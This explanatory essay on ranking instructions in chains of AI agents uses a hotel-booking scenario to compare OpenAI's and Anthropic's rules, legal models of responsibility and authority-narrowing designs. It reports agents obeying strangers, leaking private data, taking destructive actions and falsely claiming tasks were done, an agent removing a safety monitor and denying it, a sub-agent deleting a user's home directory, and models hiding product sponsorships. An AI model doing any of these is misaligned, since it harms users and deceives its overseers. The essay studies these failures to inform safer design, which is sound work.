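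An agent would be almost useless if users had to explicitly delegate authority every time. Booking websites, for example, contain many instructions such as "enter the guest's surname", and users don't want to approve each one. OpenAI therefore clarified in October 2025 that the model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, as long as this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

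Sela's sub-agent could rely on that exception when it asks for Maya's travel dates, which it needs to find a room. A request for her passport is harder to justify. OpenAI counts sending sensitive data to a tool as a side effect, and it tells the model to consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the task requires the information. Searching for a room doesn't require a passport scan, and Northway's assistant knows nothing about Sela beyond its registry entry, so the assistant should refuse or ask Maya.

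KIberblick reports that under the October 2026 version, the model also shouldn't use information merely because it has it, and should consider whether the information suits the audience. For example, if a user has told the model about her pregnancy, the model shouldn't mention it in a draft message to her colleagues. Mowshowitz adds that in this version, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when it explains what root rules are for.

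The ranking works only if the application that calls the model labels each message correctly. API customers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages. If Northway's code inserts Sela's reply into the conversation as a user message, the model will give Sela the same authority as Maya. That would be Northway's mistake, and a model that followed the ranking perfectly would make the effects worse.

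Maya's rank also doesn't carry over when Northway's assistant passes her request to Sela's sub-agent. In the sub-agent's conversation, Sela is the API customer, Northway's assistant probably appears as the user, and Maya isn't a participant. Her €1,000 limit has authority there only if Northway's assistant includes it, and even then Sela's standing instructions rank above it.

### Agreeing on a scope before the agent starts

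OpenAI addressed this problem in a root rule of September 2025, and the October 2025 version sets out the rule in full. Before an agent starts a long task, it and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, what data it may use and when it must stop and ask. The product's design can establish this scope, or the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a budget. The assistant replies with the dates, the hotel area and a proposed budget of $4,000, then waits for the user to agree.

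The agent must then keep to the scope, even if going beyond it seems to serve the user. Every scope also has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. OpenAI warned against scopes so narrow that they cause the alert fatigue IMDA describes.

The model could not create sub-agents without authorisation, a restriction that also covered other high-risk activities such as hacking and deception. An agent that delegated work had to ensure that every sub-agent and outside party, and any sub-agents those parties used, kept to the same scope and respected later changes, including a request to stop.

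If Arden had trained its model on this rule and the model had followed it, the missing limit wouldn't have cost Maya her €1,400. No AI-specific law that applies to her booking requires as much as this rule does. But a model can't do everything the word "ensure" requires. Northway's assistant can send Sela the limit and ask for confirmation, but it can't make Sela's software keep to the limit, and it can't check whether the sub-agent has passed it to a fourth firm.

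The rule itself also has a gap. The scope can change only if "the original user or developer" approves, and "developer" means the API customer, so Northway could arguably widen a scope that Maya had narrowed.

The October 2026 revision tightened some parts of this guidance and loosened another. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now says the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An assistant that may not spend €2,400 therefore can't have a sub-agent spend it. The rule doesn't clearly cover an assistant that forgets to tell its sub-agent about the limit.

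OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from the root level to the user level. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Cancelling a stranger's hotel room seems to be a clear example of the second kind. But users can override user-level rules, so if Maya told the assistant to cancel other people's bookings, the side-effects rule alone wouldn't stop it. The root rules might, since they also cover breaking the law. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

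A new root rule on human oversight requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, and forbids it from hiding relevant information from them. The rule helps if someone at Northway notices the €2,400 booking in time to stop it.

### Anthropic's principals

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, uses "principal" for a party whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The three kinds of principal are Anthropic, operators and users. An operator is a company or person that builds on Claude through Anthropic's API, so in Maya's case the operator would be Northway. The term is narrower in agency law, where Arden would not be a principal because the assistant does not book the room on Arden's behalf.

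Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but states that the order isn't strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted manager. It should follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Claude should also trust an operator less if the operator asks for something clearly harmful.

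Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against them, so users also have some protections that an operator can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if someone's life is at risk. It shouldn't deceive or manipulate users in ways that damage their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to help with illegal acts against users, such as unauthorised data collection or breaches of consumer law.

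Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so another AI agent can be either. When Claude directs its own subagents, it acts as their operator, their user or both. What they send back is input for Claude to assess, and has no more authority than a search result or a document. AI agents that aren't principals have no right to instruct Claude, though Claude should be polite to them if they behave properly.

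Anthropic also says that if an agent without the power to approve something reports that a person has approved it, Claude should treat the message only as a report of an approval. Authority can't grow as work passes from one agent to the next. Claude should check important approvals against other information, especially for harmful or irreversible actions. If Northway's assistant told Sela's sub-agent that Maya had agreed to €2,400, and the sub-agent ran on Claude, it would have reason to ask for proof before it paid for a non-refundable room.

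According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character, and the October revision widened the difference. Ranked rules suit someone who wants to predict what an assistant will do with a spending limit. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgement, which may help in situations that no rule anticipated.

### Partner hotels, a cheap room and a passport

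Suppose Maya asks for the cheapest room in the centre. An independent hotel has one for €620, while the cheapest partner hotel charges €780. Northway's standing instruction is to favour partners. Sela's sub-agent then sends a message asking for her passport.

| Situation | OpenAI's order | Anthropic's order |
|---|---|---|
| Northway favours partners, Maya wants the cheapest room | Northway's instruction prevails if the two really conflict | Northway may steer the choice but not turn the assistant against Maya |
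| Maya asks whether €780 is the lowest price | The assistant should answer truthfully | It may not deceive her to her disadvantage, whatever Northway wants |
| No partner has a room for under €1,000 | Northway never asked the assistant to exceed the limit, so it should tell Maya | The same |
| Sela's sub-agent asks for the passport | A tool output without authority, so refuse or ask Maya | Information from a party that isn't a principal, so refuse or ask Maya |
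| Northway's assistant directs a sub-agent of its own | The sub-agent should work under the same scope | The assistant is the sub-agent's operator or user |

The two orders lead to much the same result for most of the booking. The assistant can put the €780 room first but shouldn't describe it as the cheapest. If Northway only meant to prefer partners when prices are similar, both companies would want the model to infer this and book the €620 room.

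The orders differ most if Northway goes further and forbids the assistant to mention other hotels. In a similar example from OpenAI, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers back to its own products, and OpenAI considers it correct for the assistant to comply. Anthropic would also allow the restriction, but would want the assistant to tell Maya that it can't help her look for non-partner hotels. She could then find the €620 room herself, which would save her €160.

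The stranger gives the model no instructions and so has no rank in either order. The rules about harm protect the stranger instead, which is one reason to doubt that ranking instructions could replace liability.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A language model receives its whole conversation as one stream of text. Markers show where each message begins and who sent it, but nothing forces the model to treat the messages differently, so it has to learn to do so from examples.

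OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues set out the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). For compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, put the parts in messages at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. A version of GPT-3.5 trained this way became much more resistant to manipulation, including kinds it hadn't seen in training, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

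That side effect is a general problem, because a model can score well on conflicts between instructions by ignoring almost everything that users and tools send it. Such a model would be bad at booking travel. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers tried to prevent such shortcuts. They used tasks that a short program could grade and that were so simple that a failure almost certainly meant the model had ranked the instructions wrongly. They trained GPT-5 mini on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of other abilities.

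Training on simple conflicts teaches a model to recognise who ranks higher. Maya's case also requires it to recognise whether there is a conflict, which a short program can't easily grade. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that many examples in the new Model Spec have answers that several principles already support, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI seems to accept that ranking instructions isn't enough on its own. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods for this and will publish results later.

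### What the tests found

OpenAI has tested its models against the whole Model Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 80% for o3. GPT-5 scored 82% in its quick "Instant" form and 89% in its "Thinking" form, which reasons before it answers. The later GPT-5.3 Instant scored 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI also found that its models followed the chain of command more closely over time.

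These figures cover tone and personality as well as the ranking of instructions, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 87% doesn't mean it obeys the wrong party in 13% of conflicts. Comparing the models is more informative. The Thinking models did better than the Instant models of about the same age, which suggests that reasoning before answering helps. However, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below the older GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI has since released more capable models, but *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

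Independent tests have focused on conflicting instructions. *IHEval* (2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, with both compatible and conflicting instructions. All the models tested did markedly worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Those models are now old, and training such as *IH-Challenge* has since raised scores on such conflicts.

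*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) sets a harder test, in which instructions have up to 12 levels of privilege instead of the usual three or four, and the model must work out which ones apply. The 853 tasks involve writing code or following detailed instructions. Even the leading models of the time got only about 40% right when there were many conflicts.

Booking a hotel for a business trip could involve close to twelve levels of authority. Northway, Maya's employer, the employer's travel department, Maya's manager and Maya herself might all give instructions, followed by Sela's sub-agent, the registry and the hotel's website. A model that has only two ranks, "developer" and "user", has to fit all these parties into them and infer from the text that a manager can override an employee but not the travel department's spending cap.

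### Agents that obeyed people who didn't own them

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed what happens when nobody has ranked the parties beforehand. They gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage, lasting memory and access to a chat service, and let them run commands on a computer. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that Andrew's gym assistant used. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, some normally and some trying to make them fail.

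In the 11 cases the paper describes, agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and took destructive actions on their own systems. Some accepted a false claim about who was writing to them. Unsafe habits also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it hadn't.

The researchers think this happened partly because the agents couldn't reliably identify whom they served and whom their actions affected. An owner, a colleague and a stranger can all write to the same chat channel, and their messages look similar. Training a model to put system messages above user messages doesn't help much if the owner's and the stranger's messages both arrive as user messages. The agents often tried to help whoever had written most recently or most insistently.

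The study was designed to find failures, and it doesn't show how often they occur. It involved only a few agents with unusually broad access, and some resisted attempts to misuse them. It is still useful evidence for Maya's case, because Northway's assistant also exchanges messages with parties it can't easily identify. An assistant that answers whoever asks would have sent Sela the passport scan without any commercial instruction from Northway.

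Failures also occur inside the companies that wrote the rules. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Small failure rates add up over a chain of agents. If each of four agents respects and passes on a spending limit 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the limit survives all four in only about 81% of bookings. These figures are invented, and agents that share a model may well fail on the same bookings. But even with a much better model, it wouldn't be safe to rely on instruction ranking alone for payments.

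OpenAI's 2025 guidance on scope recommended recording the agreed scope in a structured form, with separate fields for the tools an agent may use, its deadline and its maximum cost, so that other software can check it. If Northway had recorded €1,000 as the maximum cost and its payment system had checked every charge against that figure, the €2,400 payment would have failed, whether the model had put Northway, Maya or Sela first.

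## Should the order of instructions follow legal responsibility?

A payment check can enforce Maya's €1,000 limit, but it can't settle whether to book the €620 room or the partner hotel's €780 room. For that choice, it matters whose instructions rank higher. If Arden follows OpenAI's order, Arden's instructions come first, Northway's second and Maya's third. None of the bodies of law in the earlier sections divides responsibility in that order.

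### The argument for a match

Whoever directs an act should answer for it, because otherwise they can profit at someone else's expense. Suppose Northway earns an extra €60 when Maya books the €780 room. If its instruction prevails and it bears none of the cost, it gains €60 by making her pay €160 more. If it has to reimburse her the €160, it loses €100 and will drop the instruction.

Whoever is responsible for an act should also be able to direct it. If Maya had to pay for every mistaken booking but the assistant could ignore her limit, she could protect herself only by no longer using it. Tomašev and colleagues link authority and responsibility in their definition of delegation, which includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task.

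The order of instructions can't match legal responsibility exactly. The argument for linking them is about who bears the loss after any recourse. Lawmakers may make Northway pay the stranger first because Northway is the party the stranger can find, and an insurer may pay despite having no part in the booking. Neither payment is a reason to let the payer choose Maya's hotel. Control can also be divided, so Arden can decide that its model never helps with fraud and Maya can decide what she spends, without either outranking the other on everything.

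### Data-protection law puts the deployer above the developer

Article 28(3) of the GDPR requires a contract that commits the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. Article 29 applies the same restriction to anyone with access to the data who works under the controller's or processor's authority. Both make an exception for what EU or national law requires. The processor must then tell the controller before it goes ahead, unless the law forbids telling it. The exception exists because contracts can't override the law, according to a summary of one of the Board's opinions published on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian regulator's website.

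When Arden runs the model for Northway, the law takes priority, followed by Northway's instructions and then Arden's. On a work trip, the instructions of Maya's employer rank above those of both firms. If Maya uploads a colleague's passport for her employer, Article 29 covers her too, so she couldn't have the assistant use the passport for her own purposes.

This reverses the order in current models, but the two orders conflict less than it seems. The GDPR restricts what a processor does with personal data. If Northway tells the assistant to guess guests' religions from their names and Arden's training makes it refuse, Arden hasn't used the data for a purpose of its own. The orders conflict when a top-level rule makes the model do something extra with the data, such as sending Arden copies of passports for safety research. Arden would then become a controller, unless Northway had instructed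 the copying.

Article 28(3) also requires a processor to tell the controller immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data-protection law. This duty falls on Arden, whose staff may never read Northway's instructions. The model reads them, but it may be talking only to Maya, and a refusal shown to her doesn't warn Northway. Arden would need to give the model a way to warn someone at Northway who can change the instruction.

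### Agency law puts the principal first

If Northway is Maya's legal agent, its duties of obedience and loyalty require it to put her instructions above its own preference for partner hotels. A spending limit also doesn't entitle a legal agent to the whole amount. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a legal agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000 and may not bill the full sum and keep the difference.

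Ranking the deployer above the user makes this kind of disloyalty easy. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when their standing instructions told them to. They did this by omitting information and slanting what they presented, without explicitly lying. Requiring the assistant to answer truthfully would therefore protect Maya only if she thought to ask whether there was a cheaper room.

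The user isn't always the principal, though. *Agents Aren't Agents*, which seems to be an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a passenger who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent for a flight under $300. The passenger is the airline's customer, and the AI agent works for the airline, much as a ticket clerk would. In another example, an invented company called LitAI acts as new authors' legal agent and uses AI agents to pitch their manuscripts to publishers.

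Putting the deployer first suits the airline but not LitAI or Northway, where it lets the legal agent overrule the principal. A model can't reliably tell these cases apart if it knows only who wrote the system prompt. The deployer could state whom the assistant works for, both in the product and in the model's instructions. If Northway told customers that the assistant worked for them, their instructions should rank above Northway's commercial preferences.

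Rules for intermediaries don't require loyalty to anyone, so a relay or a registry can qualify for the shields without preferring Maya to Northway. Cheong and colleagues note that loyalty duties have never fitted platforms well, because platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely receive a specific task from any of them. That reason no longer applies once a service accepts a task from Maya.

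| Rules | Whose instructions count | What limits them | Difference from current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection law | The controller's: Northway's on a private trip, often the employer's on a work trip | EU and national law | The deployer ranks above the developer on how to use personal data |
| Agency law | The principal's, often the user's | The law and what the legal agent agreed to do | The user ranks above a deployer that works for them |
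| Intermediary rules | The sender's, for delivering a message | Bans on illegal content | The service shouldn't add preferences of its own |

### High rank, little risk

Arden's rules prevail over everyone else's, but its contract with Northway may exclude most of what Arden would otherwise owe, and Maya has no contract with Arden. *Agents Aren't Agents* explains that US courts generally let parties change a legal agent's duties by contract if the principal consents, and users routinely consent without any bargaining power. Some professions have duties that a contract can't remove. California, for example, licenses talent agents and forbids them to split fees with employers. Most of the work AI agents do, such as managing email, has no such rules.

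Maya's instructions rank below those of both firms, yet Northway's terms may leave her with the loss. The paper warns that providers can also ask users to approve an action after the AI agent has taken it, which makes a harmful result look like the user's own decision. If the assistant reports a €2,400 booking and Maya clicks "OK" to close the message, Northway may argue that she ratified it. Ranking her higher would give her more say over the booking without changing the terms.

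The stranger has no rank in the order of instructions, and assigning one would be risky because an assistant that obeyed anyone who claimed to be affected would be easy to hijack. The agents that followed instructions from non-owners showed this risk.

### Do safety limits justify the top rank?

Developers can reply that somebody has to be able to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb. Cheong and colleagues agree that undivided loyalty to one user could be dangerous, because a perfectly loyal AI agent would ignore the developer's safety limits.

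The safety argument justifies a veto over dangerous acts, but not a top-level instruction to recommend Arden's own booking service, which would protect nobody. OpenAI's published top-level rules are mostly prohibitions, so the argument covers many of them. A few require the model to act, such as the rule that it must cooperate when authorised people pause it. These are defensible too, because they protect people other than the developer. A rule's purpose is therefore a better test than whether it forbids or requires an action.

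A veto can also fail. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that people can bypass developers' safety limits at relatively low cost, and the payday-loan results suggest that those limits often don't cover financial harm to users.

If Arden keeps the final decision on which dangerous requests its model refuses, it should be responsible when those refusals fail because of poor training, since Northway can add filters but can't retrain the model. The safety argument for ranking Arden's instructions first is therefore also an argument against letting Arden disclaim all liability. The same argument supports much less liability for a hotel price that Arden had no part in setting, unless Arden's training made the model unreliable at following limits.

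### Can an agent with several masters be loyal?

Cheong and colleagues doubt that an AI agent can be loyal to its user, because the firms that shape its behaviour have their own interests. Under the *Restatement*, a legal agent may serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent, which Maya can't give to instructions she has never seen.

But human travel agents also take orders from an employer and use booking systems that other companies designed, and the law can still hold their firm to a duty of loyalty. So the argument, like Kolt's objections, is weaker against making Northway the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself concludes that the provider has to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. In practice, though, Northway would still be promising loyalty that its model might not provide.

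Desai and Riedl want developers to make loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest part of alignment work. Senator Warner's draft would impose similar duties by law. Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the conditions that traditionally justify duties of loyalty (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

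Another proposal from the workshop would have AI systems owe such duties to a wide range of people, including the general public, and balance those duties against each other. This would give the stranger's interests some weight, but it would also leave the model to decide whose interests prevail, which a ranking is supposed to settle in advance.

### Putting the law above every instruction

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would rank the law above every party. It proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when their principals order them. It warns against the alternative, an "AI henchman" that serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it.

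Their argument draws on agency law. A human legal agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and is personally liable for carrying one out. An AI agent can't go to prison or lose its savings, so its designers have to build in the reluctance that those threats produce in people. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the law already does something similar with companies. US states grant charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duties to it.

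This fits both the GDPR's exception for legal requirements and the limit on obedience in agency law. It would help the stranger, who has legal rights but no place in the order of instructions. If Maya told a law-following assistant to free a room by cancelling someone else's booking, it should refuse. This approach would help less in the actual case, because nobody gave that order and Sela's sub-agent may not have recognised the cancellation as unlawful. It also doesn't settle conflicts between lawful instructions, such as whether to show Maya the €620 room.

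O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest when the agents exercise government power, because immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They are unsure where else the law should require obedience, and hotel booking is far from their main concern. They also don't insist that agents obey every law perfectly.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Some workshop participants worried that this would draw attention away from developers. Others asked how a court could fairly judge an AI agent that had no right to defend itself. The first worry matters more for Maya, because Northway might argue that the assistant had breached its own duty. O'Keefe and colleagues intend their proposal to complement liability, so legislators could state that an AI agent's breach never reduces what the firms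 owe.

It may also be hard to build. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) regards it as an open question whether researchers can make AI agents treat the law as binding rather than comply only outwardly. Specification gaming, as in the gym case, makes it hard to test which they are doing. The workshop report describes another possible failure, in which an AI agent learns that men commit more violent crimes and refuses a man's request that it would accept from a woman.

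### Authority that only narrows

Many of the conflicts in Maya's chain involve lawful acts that nobody authorised. One rule could cover most of them: a sub-agent never has more authority than it received, and every limit set higher up the chain still applies to the task.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, turns this into conditions that software can check. The sub-agent's permissions and scope must fall within those of the agent that delegated the work. Its authority must end no later, and its budget can't exceed what remains of the other agent's. If several sub-agents work at once, their budgets together must fit within the remainder:

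B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B(remaining)

The last condition is easy to miss. If Maya's assistant sends two sub-agents to book a room and tells each to spend no more than €1,000, both can obey and she can still pay €2,000. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) makes the same point about two agents that each have permission for one purchase. The sub-agents can avoid this by reserving money from a shared budget before spending it. Once one has reserved €700 of the €1,000, the other can reserve no more than €300.

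The rule also needs to treat anything a grant doesn't mention as refused. If a sub-agent can spend only what the grant expressly allows, a grant with no stated limit gives it a budget of zero, and Sela's sub-agent would have had to ask before spending anything.

The stranger benefits too. Maya had no authority over the stranger's booking, so she couldn't pass any on to Northway or Sela. But Sela may have its own hotel login that can cancel any of its customers' rooms. Wei and Xiong discuss this old security problem, called the "confused deputy", in which a program uses its own broad powers on behalf of someone who has fewer. Sela's sub-agent should therefore use only the authority that comes with Maya's task, and the hotel's system should check whose booking it is cancelling.

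Researchers haven't settled how to narrow an agent's authority each time a task is delegated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing as an intuition shared by a few early sources, and notes that there is no agreed way to describe a task precisely enough for machines in terms that users can follow. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that existing standards can record a chain of delegation but don't make each link's authority narrower than the one before.

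### Testing the rule on the lost price limit

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents keep to a user's limits when they delegate work. The agents received 600 harmless office tasks in which the user had said that some actions needed their approval. In one, the agents had to prepare a batch of supplier payments without sending any. Nobody tried to trick the agents. The table gives averages for five models.

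| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Networks of equals | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Supervisors made the agents more productive but also much more likely to overstep. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first hand-over, as Maya's did. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, often dropped the limit when it delegated. Copies of Sol working under it still took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks, but the rate rose to 24.9% when Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano instead.

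Xu and colleagues report a similar case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised.

Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In the first, agents passed a policy down the chain and could tighten it but never loosen it. This stopped every unauthorised action but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. The agents couldn't foresee what later steps would need, so they passed on too little authority. The second checked every action against a policy that was based on the user's original request and kept outside the chain. It blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls and reduced unauthorised actions with every model, though not to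 zero. In these runs the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a person who read the requests might have stopped more unauthorised actions.

The results support the rule, but they don't support trusting each agent to restate it. One system ran all the agents in the experiment, so the original request was easy to consult. Northway and Sela would need something like a signed purchase mandate to check the payment against Maya's own limit.

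The tools would also have to check it. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey which found that about 40% of 7,973 live servers offering tools to AI agents let anyone use those tools without proving who they were.

### Testing the rule on two users

Suppose Maya shares the trip with her friend Ben, and both can instruct the assistant. They agree to split the price of a room equally. Maya will pay up to €500 and Ben up to €650. Ben then finds a room with a sea view for €1,150 and tells the assistant to book it.

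Both rank as users, so a model that followed the latest instruction would book the room and charge Maya €575. Under the narrowing rule, Ben can't authorise that charge, because he never had authority over her money. The joint booking needs permission from both of them, which *Overlaying Governance* calls group delegation. If they split the cost equally, they can only book a room costing €1,000 or less. The assistant could still ask Ben whether he would pay €650, which would cover the room with Maya's €500.

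The rule is less useful when Maya and Ben want different things. If Maya prefers a quiet street and Ben wants to be near the station, both rooms may be within their limits, so the assistant needs another way to choose. Requiring both to agree also favours whoever minds less if nothing is booked, since Ben could reject every room until only his favourite was left. A company can avoid this by naming someone to decide, such as the manager whose budget pays for the trip, but friends would have to agree on that person themselves.

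If Maya were selling Ben her place on the trip, she would want a high price and he would want a low one. Narrowing would stop the assistant from spending more than Ben allowed or accepting less than Maya did, but it wouldn't determine the price between those limits. Agency law would let one legal agent negotiate for both only if each gave informed consent. Using separate assistants would be simpler.
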